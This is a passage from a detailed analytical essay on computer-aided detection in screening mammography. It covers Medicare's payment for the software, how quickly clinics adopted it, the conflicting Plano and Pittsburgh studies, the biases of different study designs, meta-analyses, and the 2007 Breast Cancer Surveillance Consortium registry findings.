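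The fee made CAD attractive to busy clinics. Timothy Freer, a radiologist who had studied CAD, had a centre in Texas that bought two systems with list prices of $180,000 to $200,000 each. Vendors and users told AuntMinnie that a clinic needed 15 to 20 mammograms a day to break even. If every insurer had paid Medicare's 2002 rate, that many mammograms would have brought in about $67,000 to $89,000 over 250 working days, enough to recover the price of one system in two to three years. Freer's centre read 100 to 140 a day and could have recovered the price of both its systems in about a year. But Freer said that most American facilities had too few patients to break even.

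### How quickly clinics adopted it

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) gives the adoption figures that span the longest period. The other figures below come from AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study* and from *Computer-Aided Interpretation of Mammograms*, a National Cancer Institute page about a study published in 2007.

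| Year | Share read with CAD | Group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | under 5% | US screening mammograms | Lehman and colleagues |
| 2006 | 60.5% | Medicare | AuntMinnie |
| 2007 | about 30% | US mammograms | National Cancer Institute |
| 2008 | 74% | Medicare screening mammograms | Lehman and colleagues |
| 2012 | 83% | Screening mammograms in the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium | Lehman and colleagues |

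The figures for 2006 and 2007 are hard to reconcile. Women on Medicare get about a third of the country's screening mammograms. If clinics used CAD for 60% of these women but only 30% of all women screened, they must have used it for about 15% of the rest. That seems unlikely, because the same clinics and machines served both groups. It is more likely that the 30% figure was already out of date.

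The 2003 figure from the consortium, a group of research registries that link mammograms to cancer records, was 5%. The rise from 5% to 83% exaggerates the spread of CAD because Lehman and colleagues counted only digital mammograms read with CAD. A clinic that had used CAD on film since 2002 would enter the count only when it bought a digital machine.

Medicare figures on the software's use usually came from counting billing codes, a method that *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) describes. A bill is good evidence that the clinic ran the software, but it doesn't show how much attention the radiologist paid to the marks.

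### Was it the money?

CAD was used very little in the three years when it was approved but brought no extra payment, then reached most Medicare patients within five years of payment starting. *Diffusion of Computer-Aided Mammography After Mandated Medicare Coverage* (2010) linked the rapid uptake to the coverage. In *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision* (Nafziger, 2010), the marketing director of Hologic, which sold CAD, was not surprised "that reimbursement drives behavior". In the same article, Carol Lee, who chaired the American College of Radiology's breast imaging commission, said she could not imagine adopting a technology solely to make money. She compared CAD to a spell-checker, though she did not use it in her own practice at the time.

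The timing is good evidence that payment mattered, but it cannot show how much. Medicare began paying everywhere in the same month, so there were no regions without payment to use as a comparison. A favourable clinical study also appeared at about that time, in September 2001, and two competitors entered the market the following January.

Digital machines probably did a lot to spread the software later. Staff had to scan each film mammogram, which added four to six minutes per examination. Digital mammograms needed no scanning, and from April 2003 Medicare paid the CAD fee for them too, according to Axis Imaging News. By 2010, Hologic said customers ordered CAD with more than 90% of its diagnostic workstations. A clinic that was already buying an expensive digital system may have seen CAD as just another option on the order form. The effect of digital machines is hard to separate from Medicare's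 influence, though, because the same law had raised payments for digital mammography by half.

Fear of lawsuits was another motive for buying CAD. Diagnostic Imaging reported in 2001 that failure to diagnose breast cancer was the most common malpractice claim in the United States and that judgments averaged $300,000. The head of a large malpractice insurer wrote that the chance of fewer such claims was an added incentive to evaluate ImageChecker. R2 denied a rumour that it had sold the device to lawyers, but said that law firms had asked how it worked. A lawyer could run the software on an old mammogram and show a jury a mark that the radiologist had never seen. Buying CAD did not remove the risk, however, because a radiologist who had dismissed a mark might look worse than one who had never had the software.

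A shortage of mammogram readers probably also helped the software spread. AuntMinnie reported in 2002 that some centres would gladly give up double reading, which was slow and costly, if CAD proved its value. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* attributes the higher payment to Medicare officials trying to relieve a shortage of mammography radiologists. But Congress ordered the payment, and section 104 does not mention a shortage or add any payment for a second radiologist.

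### Losing the comparison group

By the time researchers had enough data to test CAD in everyday use, relatively few American radiologists still worked without it. Lehman and colleagues studied 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009, of whom 82 always used CAD, 82 never did and 107 sometimes did. Those who always used it may have differed in other ways from those who never did.

The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD seem to offer a better comparison, since each could serve as her own control, but they read relatively few mammograms without it. The typical radiologist in this group used CAD for 93% of her examinations, and together the 107 read 337,572 mammograms with it and 45,990 without it. At the study's overall rate of about five cancers per 1,000 examinations, the unaided readings would have included roughly 230 cancers, or about two for each radiologist.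 Some of these radiologists also used CAD at one site and not at another, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between sites.

A randomised trial would have avoided these problems, but rapid adoption made one harder to run. Clinics that had bought the software would have had to switch it off for half their patients and lose the fee for those women, and they might have worried about being sued over a cancer it would have marked. *Mammography and Beyond* warned in 2001 that randomisation becomes very difficult once a screening test is in common use. It gave the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, where researchers had initially struggled to assign men to an unscreened group.

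Medicare could have paid for CAD in some regions first, or only in clinics that took part in a trial. As a partial precedent, Medicare had been able since 1995 to pay for certain experimental devices while companies tested them in clinical trials.

### The cost, and the end of the fee

Lehman and colleagues put the cost of CAD at over $400 million a year. AuntMinnie's *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* cites a 2010 study that found direct costs to Medicare of more than $30 million a year. Medicare covers about a third of screening mammograms, so at the same cost per mammogram the total would be about $90 million. Private insurers may have paid more, and the $400 million may include more than fees. UCLA Health describes it as "unnecessary health costs", which could include further tests after false alarms. The $400 million figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

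At the 2003 rate, reading 1,000 mammograms with CAD cost $19,130 in fees. In the most optimistic view that Lehman and colleagues describe, this would find one additional cancer. A 2009 meta-analysis cited by Nafziger estimated 50 additional cancers per 100,000 women, or about $38,000 in fees and 24 false alarms for each additional cancer. The largest American studies later suggested that the software found no additional cancers.

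In September 2015 Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, argued in an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging that the evidence would not support Medicare coverage of CAD if somebody were proposing it for the first time. "Congress should therefore rescind the Medicare benefit for CAD use," he wrote. Whether the evidence would support new coverage is a fair test, since Congress had never applied it to CAD. Medicare stopped paying for CAD in 2018, according to UCLA Health, about 17 years after it had started.

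### Lessons for paying for AI

In *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (2022), Elmore and Lee drew four lessons from this history for newer AI systems. AuntMinnie's *What lessons can be learned from mammography CAD?* describes their argument in some detail.

They wanted researchers to study how the software's output changes a doctor's judgement, particularly when the doctor sees it before forming an opinion. They wanted payment to depend on better outcomes, such as fewer interval cancers and more detection of the invasive cancers with the worst prognosis. They asked the FDA to keep evaluating products after clearing them and called for national legislation on who is liable when a doctor using AI misses a cancer.

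Elmore and Lee also pointed out that a company could get FDA clearance for a new product by showing in a small reader study that it was no worse than an existing technology such as CAD. If CAD did not help radiologists, a new product could meet this standard without helping them either.

The lesson about payment is the one that the history of CAD supports most directly, but it is also the hardest to follow. Interval cancers take years to count, and few clinics will buy a product while they wait. Elmore and Lee suggested that insurers pay in the meantime, on condition that researchers collect evidence and review it regularly. This would improve on what Congress did in 2000. But if insurers paid for AI in every clinic from the first day, there could again be no mammograms read without it for comparison, however good the records were. Insurers would also need to require that some women's mammograms,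 preferably chosen at random, be read without AI.

Charging patients directly would leave plenty of women whose mammograms are read without the software, but they would be a poor comparison group, because the women who pay may be wealthier or have more reason to worry about cancer. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* considered it highly unlikely that insurers would pay extra for AI in radiology, and clinics without such a payment may charge their patients instead. Some did this with CAD. In 2002 Freer's centre charged women without Medicare $20, which it refunded if their insurer paid, and a clinic in New Jersey charged $39 to women whose insurance did not cover the software.

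## Two early clinical studies with opposite results: Freer and Ulissey, and Gur

In September 2001 *Radiology* published the largest clinical study of CAD up to then, from Timothy Freer's centre in Plano, Texas. Freer and his co-author Ulissey reported that the software had helped them find almost 20% more cancers. In February 2004 David Gur and colleagues published a study nine times as large, from an academic practice in Pittsburgh, where the number of cancers found per 1,000 women had hardly changed with CAD. Much of the disagreement comes from the different ways the two studies measured the software's effect.

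### Eight extra cancers in Plano

Freer and Ulissey used sequential reading in a year-long study of 12,860 women. One of two experienced breast radiologists read each mammogram without the software, then immediately looked again at the places ImageChecker had marked. According to Oncology NEWS International's *Use of CAD Increases the Early Detection of Breast Cancer by 20%*, the radiologists found 41 cancers on their own and another eight with the help of the marks, an increase of 19.5%.

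The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, or by about 150 women. About one in 20 of these extra women had cancer, the same proportion as among the women the radiologists had already decided to recall, which is a very good result.

The software marked 40 of the 49 cancers and the radiologists found 41 unaided, so neither was clearly better. They did better together because the nine cancers the software left unmarked were different from the eight the radiologists missed. But the software also averaged 2.8 marks per woman, according to AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can't escape CAD-enhanced mammography*, which makes about 36,000 marks in all. The radiologists dismissed 97.4% of them, and only about one mark in 4,500 led them to a cancer they had missed.

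The 40 out of 49 counts only cancers that a radiologist acted on, so it omits any that the software marked but the radiologist dismissed. The study therefore couldn't measure what share of correct marks radiologists believe, a figure CADx had to guess for Second Look.

Eight is also a small count, consistent with a true increase of anywhere from about 8% to 38%. Freer was enthusiastic about the software, but he acknowledged that it would take a larger study to find out whether other centres could match the result.

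### No change in Pittsburgh

Gur and colleagues compared mammograms from before and after their practice introduced CAD. The same 24 radiologists read 56,432 without the software and 59,139 with it. The recall rate was 11.39% without it and 11.40% with it. The detection rate rose 1.7%, from 3.49 to 3.55 cancers per 1,000 women.

Gur and colleagues' study was too imprecise to prove that the software made no difference, although some reports treated it as proof, such as HealthDay's *Computers No Better at Detecting Breast Cancer* (2004). The study's 95% confidence interval for the change in detection ran from a fall of 11% to a rise of 19%. The rates correspond to about 197 cancers without CAD and 210 with it, and a simple calculation from those two counts gives a wider range, from −16% to +24%. It is quite possible that the software had the same effect in both places, and that chance slightly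 raised Freer and Ulissey's result and slightly lowered Gur and colleagues'.

The seven busiest radiologists, who had each read more than 8,000 mammograms over three years, found slightly fewer cancers with CAD (3.49 per 1,000, down from 3.61) and recalled fewer women (11.05%, down from 11.62%). Neither change was statistically significant. If the radiologists were following the instructions, the marks could not have caused the fall in recalls, and the same is true of the similar drop in the ImageChecker study.

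If the busiest radiologists did slightly worse and the whole group did slightly better, the other 17 must have improved. Feig, Sickles and colleagues (2004) wrote to the journal about the study that August. One of them, Michael Linver, later described a separate analysis of the Pittsburgh data in which low-volume readers found nearly 20% more cancers with CAD, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *CAD boost spotting cancers shows variation*. Linver concluded that CAD was more valuable to radiologists who read fewer mammograms. (The article gives the dividing line as 8,000 mammograms a year, but Gur and colleagues used 8,000 over three years, or about 2,700 a year.)

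The idea is plausible, but it rests on a small number of cancers. If the seven busiest radiologists read three quarters of the mammograms in each period, the other 17 would have gone from finding about 3.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms to 3.7, an increase of 19%, close to Linver's figure. That would be roughly 44 cancers without CAD and 55 with it, and a difference of 11 could easily be chance. Their recall rate would also have risen, from about 10.7% to 12.4%. So even if the improvement was real, these radiologists found more cancers partly by recalling more women.

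### What a second look can and cannot show

Sequential reading keeps the women, the films and the radiologist the same, so a study with only 49 cancers could detect an effect.

The drawback is that the marks can only add recalls, so the number of cancers found can rise or stay the same but cannot fall. Freer and Ulissey could have found that CAD was useless, but not that it made radiologists miss cancers.

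It could do that if radiologists read less carefully when they know help is coming. Robert Nishikawa, a physicist at the University of Chicago who worked on CAD, raised this possibility when Freer presented the results in 2000. Many of the early cancers that the software picked up were small clusters of microcalcifications, which it was known to be good at finding. Nishikawa suggested that the radiologists might have overlooked calcifications because they knew this. He said in a 2011 talk that busy radiologists who know they will get a second chance may do only "a cursory read" the first time. AuntMinnie's *Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011) covers the talk in detail.

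A little carelessness on the first reading could make the software's benefit look larger than it was. Suppose that without any software the radiologists in Plano would have found 45 of the 49 cancers, but they relaxed slightly and found only 41 on the first reading. The study would still report an increase of 19.5%, while the real benefit would be four cancers, or 9%. The radiologists would not notice their own lapse on four mammograms out of 12,860.

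The bias could also be against the software. Nishikawa pointed out that radiologists in a study may read more carefully than usual because they don't want their colleagues to see how many cancers they found only with the software's help. Their first reading would then be better than in everyday practice, and the study would underestimate the software's benefit.

*What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection* tested which bias is stronger, though not in mammography. The study compared sequential reading with a crossover design, in which readers go through the same cases on separate occasions with and without the software. In the larger of its two experiments, 19 readers looked for polyps in CT scans of the colon from 100 patients. Their sensitivity was 52.1% with the software. Without it, their sensitivity was 46.6% in the crossover design and 48.7% on the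 first look of a sequential reading. If anything, then, readers tried slightly harder when the software's marks were about to appear, and the sequential design made the software look less useful, with a gain of 3.4 percentage points instead of 5.5.

That is mildly reassuring about Freer and Ulissey's method, but these were laboratory readings, where no patients are waiting and readers have little reason to hurry. Carelessness seems more likely in a clinic in its second or third year with the software, when a reader is on the hundredth mammogram of the day. Nishikawa favoured withholding the marks in a small share of cases, so that readers know they may not get a second chance.

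The other sequential studies found smaller benefits. *Screening mammograms* (Morton, Whaley and colleagues, 2006) covered 21,349 mammograms at the Mayo Clinic. The radiologists found 105 cancers before seeing the marks and eight more afterwards, an increase of 7.6%. To find those eight, they recalled 199 more women and did 21 more biopsies. A Stanford study of 8,682 women found an increase of 7.4%, according to AuntMinnie's *Paper: R2 CAD boosts cancer detection*. Two extra cancers on top of 27 would give that percentage.

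The marks led radiologists to find eight extra cancers in Plano and eight at the Mayo Clinic. The percentage increases differ so much partly because the Mayo study was larger and its radiologists found more cancers without the marks.

| Study | Design | Recall rate without and with CAD | Cancers per 1,000 without and with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freer and Ulissey | Sequential | 6.5%, 7.7% | 3.19, 3.81 |
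| Morton and colleagues | Sequential | 9.8%, 10.8% | 4.92, 5.29 |
| Gur and colleagues | Before and after | 11.4%, 11.4% | 3.49, 3.55 |

The radiologists in Plano recalled the fewest women without the software and gained the most from its marks. Perhaps they had been dismissing many doubtful spots for which the other groups would have recalled women even without the marks. Three studies of different women are too few to be sure, but a percentage increase clearly depends on the radiologist as well as the software.

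### What a before-and-after comparison can miss

A before-and-after study avoids the problem of the careless first reading. If CAD makes radiologists search less thoroughly, the cancers they miss as a result will lower the detection rate in the period with CAD. The comparison therefore includes all of CAD's effects on the practice, good and bad.

Unfortunately, it also captures everything else that changes. Nishikawa listed the women's ages, how common cancer is among them, the radiologists' skill, and the share of women who have been screened before. Previous screening matters because a first mammogram can reveal cancers that have built up over several years. *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography* reported that film mammograms in an Australian programme found 6.50 cancers per 1,000 at first screens and 4.59 at later ones. In Plano, 27% of the women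 were having their first mammogram. At the Australian rates, if that share fell to 17%, the overall detection rate would drop by about 4%, cancelling half the benefit that Morton and colleagues measured.

Chance is an even bigger problem. Nishikawa estimated that radiologists miss fewer than one cancer per 1,000 women, and CAD can only help with those. In a before-and-after study, this small change is hard to distinguish from random variation in the number of cancers radiologists would have found anyway. He reckoned that CAD studies need to be at least five times as large as other screening studies.

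One community practice shows how the two methods can give different but correct results for the same radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD put to the test in high-volume community practice* reports that the practice credited nine of its 341 cancers to CAD alone, an increase of about 3%. Its detection rate was 3.2 per 1,000 both before and after it introduced the software. A 3% increase would raise that rate only to about 3.3, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Six of the nine cancers were DCIS, so CAD alone was credited with only three invasive cancers.

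### Nishikawa's defence of CAD

Nishikawa also objected that in a before-and-after study, the detection rate would eventually return to its old level even if CAD worked, because cancers found early are missing from later counts. The same objection applies to the Second Look projection.

Suppose 5 new cancers per 1,000 women become visible each year, every woman is screened once a year, and a cancer the radiologist misses is still there at the next screen. Without CAD, the radiologist finds 80% of the cancers present. The clinic then introduces CAD, and sensitivity rises to 90%.

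| Cancers per 1,000 women | Present | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year before CAD | 6.25 | 5.00 | 1.25 |
| First year with CAD | 6.25 | 5.63 | 0.63 |
| Second year | 5.63 | 5.06 | 0.56 |
| Third year | 5.56 | 5.01 | 0.56 |
| Long run | 5.56 | 5.00 | 0.56 |

In the first year, the radiologist finds some of the new cancers she would have missed and more of those left over from earlier years. After that, fewer are left over, and the detection rate falls back to 5.

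The result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If *n* new cancers appear each year and the radiologist finds a share *s* of those present, the number present settles at *n*/*s*. The number found is then *s* × *n*/*s*, which is just *n*. (Nishikawa's own version is slightly simpler. He assumed that radiologists always find a missed cancer the following year, so 100 cancers a year become 110 in the first year with CAD and 100 again in the second.)

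The women still benefit because they are diagnosed earlier. In this example, the average delay caused by missed cancers falls from three months to about six weeks, but the detection rate does not reflect this improvement.

In the model, the two kinds of study can also disagree indefinitely. In the long run, the radiologist finds 4.44 cancers per 1,000 before seeing the marks and 5.00 afterwards. A sequential study done in any year would report a 12.5% increase, while a comparison with the years before CAD would report none. Both would be correct, but a hospital that read the sequential study and expected 12.5% more cancer patients each year than before CAD would be wrong.

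The argument is good, but it doesn't fully explain the results in Pittsburgh. The detection rate should still rise at first, and in the example it averages 7% above its old level over the first two years. Gur and colleagues appear to have studied the practice over about three years, with CAD in use for only part of that time, so their data should include some of the temporary rise. Their confidence interval easily includes 7%. The model therefore makes their result weaker evidence against CAD, but chance, or a smaller benefit than the example assumes, has to explain the rest.

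### Cancers that do not wait for the next screen

In the simple model, a missed cancer stays undetected until the next mammogram. In practice, some missed cancers are diagnosed between screens, as interval cancers. The next screen can't find these, so catching them earlier raises the detection rate permanently.

Suppose half of the missed cancers come to light this way.

| Per 1,000 women a year, in the long run | 80% sensitivity | 90% sensitivity | Change |
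|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 4.44 | 4.74 | +7% |
| Interval cancers | 0.56 | 0.26 | −53% |

The same 0.3 women per 1,000 account for both changes. They add little to the number of cancers found at screening but make up more than half of the interval cancers. In a study with 57,000 women in each period, about the size of Gur's, detected cancers would rise from 253 to 270 and interval cancers would fall from 32 to 15. Random variation in the difference between periods is typically about 23 for detected cancers, which is more than the rise of 17, but only about 7 for interval cancers.

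This makes interval cancers a much better outcome to count. The example somewhat overstates their advantage, because some interval cancers are invisible on the earlier mammogram and no mark could help with those. In a real study, interval cancers would fall by less, so the study would need more women. Neither Freer and Ulissey nor Gur and colleagues based their results on interval cancers.

The model also leaves out women who are new to screening. These women have several years' worth of undetected cancers regardless of how good the clinic's software was the year before, so a more sensitive test would keep finding more cancers among them.

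Another omission is DCIS that would never have caused symptoms. If the software finds more of it, and radiologists would otherwise have kept missing it, the detection rate could stay higher for a long time without any benefit to the women. The Australian programme's switch to digital mammography suggests that lasting increases do happen. At repeat screens, the programme found 4.59 cancers per 1,000 with film (2002 to 2010) and 5.65 with digital machines (2006 to 2016). A temporary rise would have mostly disappeared over a decade. DCIS accounted for 0.53 of the overall increase of 1.24 per 1,000. The detection rate was already rising slowly before the switch, so the new machines may not explain the whole increase.

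Nishikawa recommended that before-and-after studies look at the size and stage of the cancers instead of their number. That is sensible if researchers count the advanced cancers per 1,000 women, because percentages are easy to misread. In Plano, the share of cancers at an early stage rose from 73% to 78% with CAD only because all eight extra cancers were early ones. There were 11 later-stage cancers both before and after the radiologists looked at the CAD marks. A sequential study can't show whether any of the eight would have become advanced by the next screen.

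### Levman's objection to measuring sensitivity

Researchers can also compare sensitivity, which accounts for interval cancers. Levman (2013) argued in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* that this comparison is also unfair to CAD. He mainly criticized two large American registry studies from 2007 and 2011.

Levman imagined a centre that finds 800 cancers a year at screening, while another 200 women are diagnosed after a negative mammogram. Its measured sensitivity is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. CAD then finds 100 more cancers, which radiologists would otherwise have found at a later screen. Measured sensitivity rises to 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8%. The centre finds 12.5% more cancers, but its measured sensitivity rises by less than two percentage points.

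This happens because the 100 cancers were already present before CAD, but nobody counted them as missed. If they had been counted, the centre's original sensitivity would have been 800 out of 1,100, or 72.7%, and the improvement would be obvious.

The arithmetic is right, but the example oddly assumes that CAD finds 100 of the cancers that would have waited for a later screen and none of the 200 that would have appeared as interval cancers before it. If CAD had found a third of each kind, only 133 interval cancers would have been left, and measured sensitivity would have risen to 87%. So Levman's problem is serious only if the software mostly finds slow cancers, and in that case it does much less good than one would expect from 100 extra cancers found.

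Levman also thought the effect might help explain why one of the registry studies found lower sensitivity with CAD than without it. It can't explain that result alone, because failing to count some missed cancers can hide most of an improvement but can't turn it into a decline. Even in Levman's example, measured sensitivity goes up.

He trusted sequential studies more, which he thought measured the improvement appropriately, but he didn't discuss whether the first reading might be careless. For before-and-after studies, he suggested using the detection rate in the first year, before the pool of missed cancers shrinks. This follows from Nishikawa's model, although a single year includes even fewer cancers to study.

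### Two ways to pool the studies

By 2008 there were enough studies to combine, though the pooled result depended on which ones were included. Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection*, pooled ten studies that compared a single reader with and without CAD. The 95% confidence interval was 0.96 to 1.13 for the effect on cancer detection and 1.09 to 1.12 for the effect on recalls, where 1 means no change. CAD had clearly increased recalls, but it was uncertain whether it had increased detection.

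Taylor and Potts also pooled 17 studies of double reading. When a programme settled disagreements by arbitration, a second reader increased detection (1.02 to 1.15) and reduced recalls (0.92 to 0.96). They concluded that there were strong grounds for preferring a second reader with arbitration to CAD. The detection intervals for the two methods overlap a great deal, so the evidence that a second reader finds more cancers than CAD is weaker than it sounds. The difference in recalls is much more convincing.

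Later that year, Chang, Nishikawa and Pesce (2008), in *Meta-Analysis of Computer-aided Detection in Screening Mammography and Independent Double Reading*, left out the before-and-after studies and pooled seven sequential studies with 55,937 women. They estimated the effect of CAD as a ratio of 1.10 (1.06 to 1.15) for detection and 1.13 for recalls. They described all the CAD studies as American, but Khoo and colleagues had published a prospective study in the British screening programme in 2005. Nishikawa disclosed that he owned shares in Hologic, which sold ImageChecker by then, and received royalties and research funding from the company.

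Their interval for detection lies entirely above 1, but this is weaker evidence than it would be in most studies, because a sequential reading can never produce a figure below 1. Nishikawa went further in 2011 and said that combining the two designs invalidated the other meta-analyses. He had good reason to distrust the detection rate in before-and-after studies, but excluding them leaves only a design that cannot detect the main way CAD might do harm.

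The results of the two meta-analyses differ less than their conclusions suggest. A 10% increase in detection is within Taylor and Potts's interval, and both teams found that recalls rose by about a tenth. Neither team pooled figures on interval cancers.

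## Outcomes in ordinary American practice: the registry studies of 2007, 2011 and 2015

To count interval cancers, researchers have to find out whether women whose mammograms looked normal were later diagnosed with cancer. A single clinic often can't do this, because a woman who finds a lump may go to a different hospital. Three large American studies of CAD avoided this problem by using records from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of registries. Their results are the main evidence that the software did little good in everyday use.

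### How the consortium counts missed cancers

A 1992 law on mammography quality called for an evaluation of how well mammography worked in ordinary practice. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC) started in 1994 in response, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium*. The institute's later page *About the BCSC* lists the consortium's data as about 7.5 million examinations of two million women, with 86,700 cancers.

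Clinics send their regional registry the BI-RADS category the radiologist gave each mammogram, along with details such as the woman's age and the time since her last screen. Once a year the registry matches these women's records with the region's tumour and pathology registries, as the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *About the BCSC* explains. A cancer diagnosed within a year of the mammogram counts as found if the radiologist recalled the woman, and as missed if the radiologist passed the mammogram as normal.

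The radiologists do their usual work, so being in an experiment can't change how they read. But the records show only the final assessment, not what the radiologist thought before seeing the computer's marks, so nobody can credit CAD with finding a particular cancer. The one-year limit also leaves some missed cancers uncounted, as Levman complained.

### Seven facilities that adopted ImageChecker

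Joshua Fenton, the physician who later urged Congress to end Medicare's payments for CAD, led the first study, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2007. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington between 1998 and 2002, according to the National Institutes of Health's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during those years. All seven used ImageChecker, and six ran it on every screening mammogram.

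| | 36 facilities that never had CAD | 7 facilities before CAD | 7 facilities with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 313,259 | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Recall rate | 11.2% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Specificity | 89.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Sensitivity | 83.7% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 14.3 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.20 |

For every 1,000 women screened, the seven facilities recalled 31 more than before, did about three more biopsies (a 19.7% rise) and found 0.05 more cancers. The changes in specificity and biopsies were far too large to be due to chance, but the rise in sensitivity was not statistically significant.

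Before they bought the software, the seven facilities recalled fewer women than the other 36. Groups that start out low often drift back towards the average, so some of the rise might have happened anyway. But Fenton's team pointed out that the recall rate rose well past the average of the other facilities. The women and the radiologists at the seven facilities had also hardly changed. Something else could still have changed at about the time the software arrived. And with only seven facilities, one or two unusual ones could account for much of the rise.

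Fenton's team also adjusted for differences between the women, the radiologists and the facilities, and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds ratio here is the odds with CAD divided by the odds without it, so 1 means no difference. With CAD, the odds that a radiologist recalled a woman with cancer were 1.46 times as high. The odds of not recalling a healthy woman were 0.68 times as high, so the odds of recalling a healthy woman were 1.47 times as high.

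Those two increases are almost identical, as they would be if the radiologists had simply become more willing to recall women whether or not they had cancer, which they could have done without CAD. The estimate for women with cancer is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 2.63), so CAD may have done better or worse than this. But there is no sign in these numbers that it helped radiologists tell cancer from healthy tissue.

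The study's main conclusion was that CAD significantly reduced accuracy, with Fenton's team estimating an AUC of 0.919 without it and 0.871 with it, a statistically significant difference. This is hard to reconcile with the sensitivity and specificity in the table, which correspond to AUCs of about 0.936 before CAD and 0.934 afterwards on the usual bell-curve model of readers' ratings. Nishikawa had similar doubts, saying that the underlying curve "looks incorrect to me", according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists pan study critical of computer-aided detection* (2007).

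The published AUC probably used the whole BI-RADS scale rather than just the decision to recall, so the two calculations need not agree exactly. It also used data from all 43 facilities, and most of the mammograms without CAD came from the 36 that never had it. Women there were older and had denser breasts, and the radiologists had more years of experience. (Diagnostic Imaging's article mistakenly describes the radiologists with CAD as more experienced.) Fenton's team adjusted for these differences, but some of the apparent loss of accuracy may still come from differences between facilities. The comparison of the same seven facilities before and after CAD is more convincing. It shows more recalls and an uncertain effect on cancer detection.

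### Why 156 cancers were too few

The study was very large for CAD research, but only 7% of its mammograms, 31,186 in all, came from facilities using the software. Of these, 156 were from women with cancer. The same facilities had screened 438 women with cancer before they adopted CAD.

With so few cancers, the rise of 3.6 percentage points in sensitivity has a margin of error of about seven points. CAD might have raised sensitivity by ten points, which would be an excellent result, or lowered it by three. If the true gain was 3.6 points, a study of this size had less than a one-in-five chance of showing it convincingly.

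Specificity is calculated from the healthy women, and the seven facilities had more than 115,000 of them, so the margin of error for the three-point fall is only about 0.4 points. A study of ordinary screening will therefore usually detect the extra false alarms long before it can detect any extra cancers. Finding a statistically significant harm and a non-significant benefit does not show that only the harm is real.

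Fenton's team estimated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD, to measure CAD's effect on sensitivity precisely. At the cancer rate in their data, each half would include about 2,000 women with cancer, and the margin of error would shrink to a little over two percentage points.

They also estimated that CAD led to 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer. The National Institutes of Health lists 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies, because it excludes the one woman who has cancer. Freer and Ulissey's radiologists made only about 19 extra recalls for each additional cancer, and those at the Mayo Clinic made 25.

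The figure of 157 recalls per additional cancer is less precise than it looks, because it depends on the uncertain rise in sensitivity. There were 5.5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in the study, so a 3.6-point rise in sensitivity would detect 0.198 more. Dividing the 31 extra recalls by 0.198 gives almost exactly 157, which is probably how Fenton's team got the number. Using the change in the number of cancers found per 1,000 women would have given about 620. If CAD did not increase sensitivity at all, no number of extra recalls would have led to an additional cancer being found.

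### More DCIS and fewer invasive cancers

With CAD, the detection rate barely changed, but DCIS rose from 28.1% to 37.4% of the cancers found. Radiologists at the seven facilities found 1.57 cases of DCIS per 1,000 women, up from 1.17, and 2.63 invasive cancers, down from 2.98.

Supporters of CAD thought this was good news. Stephen Feig, a radiologist, called it a shift to an earlier stage and said that most DCIS found by mammography would become invasive (Ridley, 2007, *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*). Levman made the same argument in 2013. Fenton replied that many of these lesions may grow so slowly that a woman would never learn she had them, or that an ordinary mammogram would catch them later, when they were invasive but still small.

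The American College of Radiology's *ACR Statement on NEJM Study Regarding CAD in Mammography* (2007) described the increase in DCIS as statistically significant. Only the increase in DCIS as a share of cancers was significant, and barely (P = 0.049), and it was partly due to a fall in invasive cancers. The increase in DCIS cases per 1,000 women could have been due to chance (P = 0.09). About 49 women had DCIS, compared with the 36 expected at the earlier rate.

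Treating DCIS can't explain much of the fall in invasive cancers. It might prevent some years later, but the facilities had used CAD for only 18 months on average. The fall also doesn't show that radiologists were missing more invasive cancers, since they found 78% of them before CAD and 80% with it. Women at the seven facilities had fewer invasive cancers to find, perhaps by chance. Including those missed, there were about 3.8 per 1,000 mammograms before CAD and 3.3 with it.

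### Objections to the 2007 study

Many radiologists attacked the study. "This study was set up to fail," Stamatia Destounis of the Elizabeth Wende Breast Clinic told Diagnostic Imaging. Critics pointed out that the ImageChecker software had improved since 2002, but that did not show that radiologists did any better with it. Fenton's team knew of no study in community practice that had found better detection with the newer versions.

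A more serious complaint was that the radiologists were new to CAD. According to Diagnostic Imaging, Ferris Hall, a Boston radiologist who wrote the journal's editorial, saw a possible flaw in the study's failure to assess how long radiologists take to adjust. Those new to CAD tend to recall too many women and may learn to ignore most of the marks. Fenton answered that an 18-month learning period would itself matter. The results also hardly changed when his team excluded the first three months of CAD use at each facility.

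This reply rules out only a short learning period. The 38 radiologists at the seven facilities had read an average of 821 mammograms each with CAD, spread over much longer than the month or two in which a busy reader could read that many. Dropping three months removed about a fifth of the mammograms in the adjusted analysis, and the rest were still read by radiologists with fairly little practice.

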